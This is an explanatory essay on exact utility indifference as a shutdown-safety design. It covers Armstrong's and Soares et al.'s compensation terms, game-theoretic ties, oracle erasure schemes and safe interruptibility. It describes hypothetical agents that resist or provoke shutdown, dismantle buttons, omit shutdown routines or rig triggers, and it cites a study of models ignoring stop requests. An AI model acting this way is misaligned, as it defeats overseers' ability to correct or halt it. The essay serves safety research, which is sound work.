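# Exact indifference as a safety property, and how small perturbations break it

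## Shutdown triggers, indifferent agents and small perturbations

Exact indifference is a safety property that some researchers want to build into artificial agents. An agent is indifferent to an event when it expects to do equally well, by its own measure of value, whether or not the event happens, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing it. The usual example is someone pressing a shutdown button. The word "trigger" covers that button and anything else the agent is meant to be indifferent to.

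Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the first technical proposal of this kind, according to *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment. An agent that is neutral about its off-switch need not have good values to leave the switch alone. But this neutrality depends on two numbers being exactly equal, which rarely happens in a system that learns its values from data.

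Current AI agents do not always stop when an operator tells them to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on a full set of tasks was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line work. Nobody built these models to be indifferent, so the results give a reason to want indifference but do not show how well it would work.

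### Expected utility, preference and ties

Most of the theory assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent favours an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is therefore 5 for carrying it and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so an expected-utility maximiser carries it.

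If the forecast changes to a 0.5 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is also worth 5 (an illustrative calculation), so the two options tie for best. The encyclopedia's rule is to choose the best act, "or one of them" if several are level, but it does not determine which one. A tie-breaking rule is whatever settles that choice, whether a designer's instruction or an accident of the code. The tie exists only at exactly 0.5. At a 0.49 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 5.1 and the agent leaves it; at 0.51 it is worth 4.9 and the agent takes it.

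Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. It is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. Indifference therefore ranks the two options as equal, which is different from not ranking them at all. Completeness is the assumption that, for every pair of options, the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. An agent whose preferences are incomplete can have a preference gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better or worse. An agent that gives every option a single real number cannot have such a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

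### The shutdown problem

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a leading statement of the problem from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing never interferes with its shutdown button.

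Arbital's entry explains why writing a shutdown routine into a capable agent's code isn't enough. If the agent can rewrite its own code, and can foresee that the routine will one day stop it from achieving its goal, it has a reason to delete the routine. The agent's goal therefore has to include shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. To do this, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) combines two utility functions. The agent should maximise the normal utility, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown utility, U_S, if somebody does. The paper describes U_N as a first attempt at specifying the programmers' goals, which may be flawed and so shouldn't be trusted, and this is why a button is wanted.

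Combining the two functions creates a new difficulty, because they share no natural scale. Adding 1,000 to every value of U_S doesn't change what the agent does after a press, but it greatly affects whether the agent prefers a press to no press.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5. It can lower that chance to 0.1 by tampering or raise it to 0.9 by provoking its operators, and neither action directly reduces its utility. The table gives the expected utility of each option for different utilities of being shut down.

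| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9.4 | 4.6 | Prevent |
| 9.9 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 9.91 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All tied |
| 10.1 | 10.05 | 10.01 | 10.09 | Cause |
| 16 | 13 | 10.6 | 15.4 | Cause |

The agent resists shutdown when shutdown is worth less than continuing, and seeks it when shutdown is worth more. The size of the difference doesn't change which option is best, so a shortfall of 0.1 produces the same choice as a shortfall of 6.

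Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both halves. If the value of shutdown is set low enough, the agent will accept a loss under U_N to make a button press less likely. If it is set high enough, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely. They point out that seeking shutdown can be harmful, because an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately do damage so that the programmers press it. They add in a footnote that a value close to the balance point may be good enough when the agent would lose a lot of utility by manipulating the button. The smaller that loss, the closer the value has to be. In the table, the agent loses nothing by manipulating the button, so the values must be exactly equal.

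Thornley proved a related theorem in 2024, for an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thorstad accepts the theorem and disputes how much it shows. One of its assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering and not about the tampering itself. Thorstad objects that a human request to shut down is itself news. It suggests that carrying on would go badly, and an agent with any respect for human wishes would also mind having defied one. (The comparison is with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting and still drops it on command.)

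This is a reasonable objection to the claim that agents in general will fight their off-switches. It helps less if the worry is that U_N is wrong, since an agent with mistaken values can take full account of the request and still rank continuing higher. After the request, an agent of the sort Thorstad describes also prefers to comply rather than being indifferent, which may be a sturdier basis for safety.

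For an agent that compares the two branches, equality looks like the only neutral point. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes how easily that neutrality is lost. Suppose an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short "life", ending in early shutdown, and a long one. If the long one becomes slightly better, or the short one slightly worse, the agent prefers the long one and may resist shutdown. After the opposite change, it may seek shutdown. "What we want is a knife edge," Thornley writes. "We'll rarely get it." Designers can try to make the branches equal by adding a compensation term to the agent's utility after a press, but the equality may not last.

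### Games, best replies and mixed strategies

Game theorists have long worked with ties of this kind, because some of game theory's central predictions depend on them. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff (a utility) for each player under every combination of strategies. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the others' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium every player is playing a best reply, so no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy.

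Matching pennies is the simplest useful case. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. Each cell lists Even's payoff, then Odd's.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one the loser would have done better by showing the other side. The game has an equilibrium only if players can use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each "pure" strategy, here heads or tails. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability y. Even then expects y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 from heads and 1 − 2y from tails. If y is above one half, Even's only best reply is heads, and if y is below one half, it is tails. At exactly one half, both are worth zero and Even is indifferent. The same reasoning applies to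 Odd, so in the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

A player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the strategies in the mixture. The payoff from mixing is a weighted average of the pure strategies' payoffs, so if one had a higher payoff than another, the player could raise the average by shifting probability to it. Nebel, Wölfl and Mattmüller (2016) state this in *Game Theory* as the support lemma: a set of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies.

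The lemma implies that, in equilibrium, Even has no reason to play heads with probability one half rather than 90%, because both give Even the same expected payoff. The equilibrium probability is one half because that keeps Odd indifferent. An agent that is indifferent about its shutdown button is in much the same position. It has no incentive to interfere with the button or to leave it alone, so its payoffs alone do not guarantee that it will do what its designers hoped.

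According to *An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004), the probabilities in a mixed strategy can describe either how one individual chooses at random on each occasion or what fraction of a population takes each action. The population interpretation suits software well because a developer may run thousands of slightly different copies of an agent.

### Where the perturbations come from

A perturbation is a small change in an agent's utilities, beliefs or moves. In a real system perturbations have at least four sources.

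The most obvious source of small perturbations is learning, since developers usually fit an agent's utilities to data rather than specify them by hand. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the common method for language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will favour. People must pick one, so someone who finds two answers impossible to compare has no way to record that, and may pick differently on another day. The reward model still gives each answer a number, and any difference between the two numbers may be little more than noise. Thornley adds that even when developers get the rewards right, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from them.

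Researchers disagree about how wrong the lesson an agent learns is likely to be. Thorstad criticises a model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which training puts no constraint on the rewards an agent learns for situations it has never met. He finds this implausible because current systems carry over a good deal from similar cases. That seems right, but generalising well only brings an agent near the intended value, and a small error is enough to break an exact tie, as with 9.9 and 10 in the table above.

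An agent's beliefs can also break its indifference. The design balances expected utilities, which depend on the agent's probabilities, so a wrong forecast can give it a preference about shutdown. Correct beliefs can do the same if the balance is set once and never adjusted. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve far more under U_N by continuing to run, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. Conversely, a heavy loss gives an agent a reason to cause its shutdown.

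Rounding in computer arithmetic can also break exact indifference. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. In the standard 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a check that the sum equals 0.3 fails. Two branches with equal values on paper can therefore differ in the seventeenth digit, and a program that picks the larger number will choose between them based on that difference.

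Finally, players sometimes make moves they did not intend. An operator presses the button by accident, a network drops the stop command, or a model that samples its output randomly produces an unlikely action. Biyani and colleagues needed a separate category for replies that were empty or malformed and so neither stopped nor continued the task. Such errors don't change the utilities, but they matter because a strategy that loses no utility when everyone else plays perfectly may lose some once others occasionally make mistakes.

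An assessor of an indifference design first has to establish what it makes equal, when, and according to whose beliefs. The next question is whether the agent's lack of preference would survive a slight improvement to one option or is a plain tie. If it is a tie, the assessor needs to know how large a payoff error would make interfering with the trigger worthwhile, and what determines which way the agent goes once the tie breaks. The assessor also needs to know whether leaving the trigger alone remains a best reply when the people and machines around the agent sometimes make mistakes, and what happens across many copies that each have their own small payoff error. Only then can the assessor judge whether a sturdier arrangement should replace the tie, which tests on a trained system would distinguish the two, and how far, if at all, anyone should rely on exact indifference.

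## Writing down what the design makes equal

Calling an agent "indifferent to its shutdown button" leaves most of the design unstated. Designs called "indifference" differ in which quantities they make equal, for which actions, and at what times. These differences determine what an agent will do even when every number is exactly right.

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference* (2010), the technical report that began this line of work, Stuart Armstrong describes an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it did anything suspicious. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

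Armstrong wants a way to get this indifference that works on a utility function its designers can't interpret. This rules out directly giving destruction the same utility as successful defection, since the designers would have to know the utility of defection. If they knew it, they could solve the problem by setting it to zero.

The method makes the explosion depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. If X = 1 the explosives go off, which the designers make very likely, and if X = 0 they fail. Armstrong then sorts the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that all the worlds in a group share the same history up to X. Within a group, E₁ is the set of worlds where X = 1 and E₀ the set where X = 0, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the agent's average utilities in each, weighted by probability. The old utility function u gives way to a new one, v:

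v = u in worlds where X = 0

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) in worlds where X = 1

The average of v over E₁ is therefore U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀), the same as the average over E₀. Suppose the agent has half built a factory and expects a utility of 80 if the explosives fail and 5 if they go off. Every world in that group with an explosion gets 75 added to its utility. The addition is calculated separately for each history, so it is only 15 if the factory has burned down and the agent expects 20 without an explosion and still 5 with one.

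For every history up to X, including everything the agent has done by then, the design makes the agent's expected utility given X = 1 equal to its expected utility given X = 0. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X then do not depend on how likely X = 1 is. Both expected utilities are calculated from the agent's own beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that if the agent's model of the world is inaccurate, designers have to equalize the expected utilities in the agent's model.

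Armstrong names two gaps in the equality. Worlds in which X never takes place keep their old utilities, so a self-improving agent might raise the utility of defecting in those worlds and defeat the purpose. The calculation also breaks down if the agent becomes certain that the explosives will not fail, because computing U(E₀) then means dividing zero by zero. This is one reason to prefer a quantum measurement, whose small chance of failure the agent cannot rule out.

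Because every history is now worth U(E₀), the agent plans as though the explosives will fail. Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that designers shouldn't simply give it that belief, because "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms and false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. If designers instead adjusted the utilities of the X = 0 worlds to match those of the X = 1 worlds, the agent would plan as though shutdown always worked.

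### A compensation term for each first action

Soares and colleagues put the equality into a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, a. It then observes whether the programmers press the shutdown button, along with anything else there is to see. Finally it takes a second action. The chance of a press may depend on a. The agent's utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

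where the compensation term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The expression E[U_N | no press; a] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. Adding it makes up for what the agent loses through a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. Subtracting E[U_S | press; a] takes away what the agent expects to gain by shutting down well, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

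Designers can calculate the compensation term f(a) without already knowing it, even though it depends on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains f(a). By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a) is a fixed number, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore takes whichever second action has the highest U_S, as the paper's Theorem 3 states.

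The central result, Theorem 4, takes a few lines of algebra. Let q be the probability of a press given action a. Then

E[U; a] = (1 − q) × E[U_N | no press; a] + q × (E[U_S | press; a] + f(a))

Substituting the definition of f(a) cancels the U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press; a] inside the bracket, so

E[U; a] = (1 − q) × E[U_N | no press; a] + q × E[U_N | no press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

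The probability q has dropped out, so the agent ranks its first actions only by how well they would serve U_N if nobody pressed the button. It won't give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely. By Theorem 5, before the observation the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is sure nobody will press the button, and it keeps acting like one if nobody does.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red one. The gambler puts all $100 in the red box and stops caring how the coin lands, but also has no reason to put anything in the blue box.

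### Indifferent to the trigger, not among actions

The design makes the press and no-press branches equal after any given action, but it does not make different actions equal to each other. If obstructing the button would slightly lower the agent's U_N, the agent leaves the button alone. If obstruction does not change U_N, the two actions tie. If obstruction raises U_N at all, the agent obstructs. Armstrong gives the example of an indifferent AI that is short of raw materials and takes the button apart to get them, and concludes that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures".

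A more serious version of the problem concerns the systems an agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software that runs the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines come to a safe halt after a press, though this would take slightly longer. The table illustrates the choice with invented numbers.

| First action | Chance of a press | U_N expected if no press | U_S expected if press | Compensation term | Expected utility |
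|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that obeys the button | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Do the same and obstruct the button | 0.01 | 99.9 | 50 | 49.9 | 99.9 |
| Do the same and provoke a press | 0.9 | 99.9 | 50 | 49.9 | 99.9 |
| Leave out the shutdown routine | 0.3 | 100.01 | −1,000 | 1,100.01 | 100.01 |

As its designers hoped, the agent neither obstructs the button nor provokes a press. But it also leaves out the shutdown routine for a gain of 0.01, even though this makes a press disastrous by U_S. Without the compensation term, software with the routine would be worth 85 and software without it about −230, so the term has removed a strong reason to build machines that stop.

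Theorem 6 generalizes this. If one action is better than another by ε under U_N given no press, and worse by δ under U_S given a press, the agent takes it, however small ε is and however large δ is. Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S. Anything that makes shutdown go worse also raises the compensation, so the two effects cancel and the agent behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function. For the same reason, an agent that can rewrite itself would drop its shutdown routine if doing so saved any effort.

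Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version escapes this failure, but that seems doubtful for the version in his 2015 paper. Armstrong proves that an agent about to switch from one utility function to another is indifferent among actions that change only the value of the second, and spoiling a future shutdown is such an action. He mentions that the agent may not be motivated to preserve the machinery for updating its values, and suggests that a small change might resolve this. He also accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in future "for a small epsilon of extra value now", because indifference requires it.

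This requirement makes the failure hard to repair. A true U_N-maximiser would take the extra 0.01 too. Designers who want the agent to behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button cannot also want it to give up U_N to stay easy to shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much U_N it should give up. They note that "at all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

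Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list conditions under which utility indifference works. Every first action that is best for U_N, assuming no shutdown request, must leave the human "vigilant", meaning that the human will ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. It must also leave the agent able to shut down fully, including any systems it has created. Each possible instruction must have some chance of occurring, and shutting down must never be harmful in itself. Under these conditions, and with a suitable penalty for failing to shut down, the agent obeys in the situations that actually arise. But whether the conditions on vigilance and the ability to shut down hold depends on which actions are best for U_N. Equality between the branches does not ensure them, so an assessor has to establish them separately.

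### How bad news comes to press the button

In the coin example of Soares and colleagues, the agent observes a coin toss and the state of the button. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can either watch or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. For simplicity, suppose nobody else touches the button.

If the agent watches, E[U_N | no press] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. By Theorem 4, these are the expected utilities of the two actions, so the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, in which case the arm presses the button and the compensation term gives the agent the 10 it would have had after heads.

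Longer odds make the effect more extreme. A lottery ticket might cost 1, pay 1,000 and win once in a million draws (again an illustrative calculation). An ordinary maximiser values it at about −1. If an agent also arranges for the button to be pressed when the ticket loses, it values the purchase at 999. Soares and colleagues worry about agents that take wild gambles and have themselves shut down in all but the best outcomes. Conversely, if the programmers would shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers.

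The trouble comes from conditioning on an event that the agent can link to other events. Armstrong's 2010 version conditions on X and compares only worlds with the same history up to X. Suppose the coin has landed tails, the arm has pressed the button, and X now determines whether the signal gets through. The coin shows tails in both branches, so the compensation brings the agent up to 0, not 10. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no better than watching. This protection lasts only as long as the agent has no influence over X.

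Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version still leads the agent to act as if it had incorrect beliefs and to take bad gambles. For example, a bet that wins 1 if the signal fails and loses 1,000 if it gets through looks like a sure gain to an agent that plans as though the signal will fail, even if the signal nearly always gets through.

Soares and colleagues think the coin problem might be solved by some form of counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent considers what its action would cause rather than what an unpressed button would indicate. They are less hopeful about the construction machinery, because the balance relies centrally on compensating the agent for damage to U_S.

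### When the balance holds

Designers also have to specify the point at which the two branches are made equal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which shutting down earns the reward the agent would expect once it has reached a state where someone can press the button. The agent may still have a reason to avoid such states. Suppose one corridor leads past the button, and an agent there expects a reward of 10 whether or not it shuts down, while another corridor has no button and leads to a reward of 12. An agent that is indifferent at the button will still take the other corridor. In the paper's example, a slight disadvantage to avoiding the button is enough to make the agent accept shutdown, so its good behaviour depends on that disadvantage. The paper suggests basing the reward for shutting down on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

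A balance that designers set only once can also go out of date. For example, an indifferent agent that wins the lottery gains a reason to prevent its shutdown. The remedy is to recalculate the compensation after each new observation, and Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that a longer model needs a separate term for every partial history. But according to Arbital, recalculation creates a dilemma for an agent that makes a series of choices. If the agent does not foresee the recalculations in its own utility function, it will disapprove of its future selves, which use a different compensation term. If it does foresee them, it knows that any damage to U_S will bring extra compensation, and the problem of Theorem 6 returns.

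### Failures that exact numbers would not prevent

Even if its compensation term is exactly correct, an agent can take apart its button for materials, build machines that don't stop, or rig the button so that bad news triggers it. Better data and more precise arithmetic would not help, because the agent is doing what the equality implies.

Perturbations cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the compensation term is too large by an amount e. The algebra above then gives

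E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a] + q × e

and the probability of a press is back in the agent's reckoning. If e is positive the agent gains by making a press more likely, and if e is negative it gains by making one less likely. An assessor can separate the two kinds of failure by working out what the agent would choose with the exact compensation term. If the bad choice remains, the fault lies in the design. If it disappears, the cause is an error in the numbers or a balance that has gone out of date.

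Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how a small error can turn success under exact balance into failure. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. Human staff check one person in a hundred and fine the robot 1 for a wrong decision about a wristband. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The trigger here is whether a guest has a wristband. The robot's expected reward per guest is 149/300, or about 0.50, if it judges guests by their looks and 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it gives everybody a wristband.

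Armstrong and O'Rourke correct this by paying the robot, when it moves from the door to the bar, an amount that cancels whatever it expects to earn there. Only the fines then affect its choice at the door. They average 1/300 per guest if it judges by looks and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by looks, as intended. The difference between the fines is only 1/600 per guest. If the payment cancelled only 99.6% of the robot's expected earnings at the bar, it would go back to giving everyone a wristband (calculated from the paper's figures).

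They also observe that exact cancellation gives the agent no reason to keep the correction, because it would expect neither a gain nor a loss from deleting it. They suggest leaving a small fraction ε of the new reward's value uncancelled. The agent then has a small stake in keeping the correction and would, they think, probably still behave as intended. This deliberately gives up exact equality, and judging by the wristband figures, ε would have to be very small.

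### Oracles that score only when nobody reads the answer

Researchers have also used indifference to control oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers, and might use them to persuade people to release it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) remove this motive by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores its accuracy against what happened. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.

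The equality here is between answers. In the branch where people read them, every answer earns exactly zero, including one that would lead to the oracle's release. In the erasure branch the answers are not equal, and this is what makes the oracle useful. If E is the erasure, F the quantity in question and o the answer, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation. A simple case is minus the squared error. The best answer is therefore the oracle's honest expectation of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the safety of the design by noting that the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it. In a variant from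 *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

Accuracy breaks the tie between answers, but its effect on the expected score is proportional to the chance of erasure. If that chance is one in a thousand and the score is minus the squared error, an answer that is wrong by 1 lowers the oracle's expected score by 0.001. Two answers that the automated scorer rates the same remain tied, even if one is phrased in a way that would manipulate its readers. The design also requires that nobody can manipulate the scorer, and that people don't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they did ask a second oracle, the first would predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

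The design leaves open what will happen once people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit when the prediction was erased, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction when it was public. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but stayed well above zero for public ones. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 when the public prediction was 6. A public prediction for that company would have to be 10.5 to come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the design does not reward the oracle for giving that number.

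### Predictors and self-fulfilling forecasts

Another design requires forecasts that remain correct after people hear them. In the company example only one number qualifies, but often several forecasts do. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is certain to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, they leave their money in and the bank survives. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same concern about a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market.

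Either forecast about the bank would make itself true, so both are perfectly accurate, and a predictor that optimizes only for accuracy is indifferent between them. Whether the bank survives therefore depends on whatever rule or accident selects the forecast.

Even this equality holds only between forecasts that are equally certain. Under the squared-error score, a correct forecast of 50% earns −0.25 on average, while a correct forecast of 0% or 100% earns zero. A predictor that can choose between self-fulfilling forecasts will therefore favour the ones that make the world more predictable. It may also choose a forecast that isn't self-fulfilling. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* reports that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only reporting the true expectation maximises the expected score), the world could respond to forecasts in a way that gives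 a dishonest forecast the highest expected score.

Suppose a forecast of 50% leaves the true chance of an event at 50%, and each further 10 points on the forecast adds 6 points to the true chance. Only the 50% forecast is self-fulfilling, and it scores −0.25. A forecast of 100% produces a true chance of 80% and scores −0.20, so a predictor that maximizes its score will forecast 100% even though this is wrong. If each 10 points added only 4 points, the honest forecast of 50% would score best. If they added exactly 5, every forecast from 0% to 100% would score −0.25, and the predictor would be indifferent among them.

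## Telling fragile ties from ties that survive

A predictor that is indifferent only when each 10 points on its forecast add exactly 5 points to the true chance will hardly ever be indifferent, since the figure could as easily be 4.99 or 5.01. Other ties don't depend on an exact number. For example, two routes to the same room tie however much an agent values being in the room. If an agent has no preference about its trigger, an assessor needs to know whether the reason is a fragile tie, a tie that survives small changes, or no tie at all.

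### Generic payoffs

Suppose an agent cares about just two outcomes, "keep working" and "shut down". Their utilities can be plotted as a point on a plane, such as (10, 4). The points that give a tie, such as (4, 4) and (10, 10), all lie on one diagonal line. If learning adds a random error to the utilities, and the error comes from a continuous distribution over the plane, a tie survives with probability zero because the line has no area. This is true however small the errors are.

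Near-ties still happen by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that designers aim at (10, 10) and each utility has an independent error, uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. The two utilities will then be within 0.001 of each other about 1% of the time, and within 0.000001 about once in 100,000 times.

A property is generic if it holds for all payoffs except a set of measure zero, such as a line in the plane. Game theorists often use a slightly stricter definition. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), for example, payoffs are generic if they lie outside a lower-dimensional set that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. Unequal utilities are generic under both definitions.

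The argument has two exceptions. An error that shifts both utilities by the same amount leaves them equal, and rounding can create ties as well as break them. For example, 9.97 and 10.02 both become 10 in a format that stores only whole numbers.

The argument extends to acts with uncertain results. The difference in expected utility between acts A and B is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(o) − P_B(o)] · U(o)

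In a numerical tie, the acts give different probabilities to some outcomes, so the sum is zero only for special values of U, and a small error in one of those values will usually break the tie. In a structural tie, the acts give every outcome the same probability, so each bracket is zero and the acts tie whatever the utilities are.

The compensation term of Soares and colleagues can produce either kind of tie, depending on how developers compute it. The design calculates the term from U_N and U_S, so if learning distorts either utility and the program uses the distorted values throughout, the two branches stay equal. If developers instead estimate the term separately, or train a network to approximate it, the branches are only approximately equal, and small errors can break the tie.

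### A structural tie in a small game tree

A game tree shows who moves at each point and where each sequence of moves leads. Suppose an agent can finish its job now, which ends the game, or continue. If it continues, an operator either presses the shutdown button or waits. If the operator waits, the agent chooses between a small extension of the job and a large one.

A strategy in such a game specifies a choice at every point where the player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier choice rules out. The agent therefore has four strategies, with these outcomes:

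| Agent's strategy | Operator would press | Operator would wait |
|---|---|---|
| Finish now (would have chosen small) | Finished | Finished |
| Finish now (would have chosen large) | Finished | Finished |
| Continue, then small | Shut down | Small extension |
| Continue, then large | Shut down | Large extension |

The two "finish now" strategies tie because both end the game at once, so they still tie if the utility of finishing changes from 3 to 10 or to −7. The two "continue" strategies also tie if the operator would press.

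The payoffs can be generic in the tree, where all four outcomes can have different utilities, but not in the table, where four of the eight cells must share one value and two others must share another. If each cell had its own independent error, all these ties would break.

*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* defines generic payoffs on the tree. Each strategy's payoff is then a sum of the utilities at the ends of the tree, weighted by the probability of reaching them, so changing those utilities leaves the structural ties intact. The choice of definition affects which theorems hold for generic games. A game with generic payoffs in the table has finitely many equilibria, but one with generic payoffs in the tree can have infinitely many, because a player who finishes at once can often mix the two "finish now" strategies in many proportions without changing the outcome. *On the Relation Between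 Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* argues that tables are in general inadequate representations of trees. Tables almost always have generic dynamics when players learn or evolve, while trees in general do not.

For an AI agent, the right definition depends on where the errors enter. Some agents learn a utility for each outcome and use a model of the world to calculate the value of each action. Their payoff errors occur at the ends of the tree, so structural ties survive. An agent that learns a separate score for each action has errors in the cells, so two actions with identical consequences can get different scores.

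Shutting down and carrying on are different outcomes, so designers can't usually get a structural tie about a shutdown button from the tree alone. They have to stop the trigger from entering the agent's evaluation. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle does this with a rule that gives zero reward for every answer people read, and some reinforcement-learning algorithms do it without being designed to.

### Safe interruptibility

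A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers think the outdoor work is more important.

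Their remedy is to interrupt the robot by temporarily overriding its behaviour, so that in the training data it seems to have decided to stop. An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if repeated overrides don't prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated future reward from taking action a in state s. After the agent takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, two common algorithms move the estimate towards different targets:

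Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here γ is a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, and half the time an operator presses a button that stops the agent there, leaving it with 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning records 10 as the value of entering the corridor, because the best next action is still to walk on. Sarsa records 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Now suppose the agent can disable the button first, which reduces its total reward by 1. Both algorithms value this option at 9. The Q-learning agent leaves the button alone, because 10 is more than 9, while the Sarsa agent disables it. The Q-learning agent's estimate stays at 10 even though it collects only 5 on average in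 the corridor.

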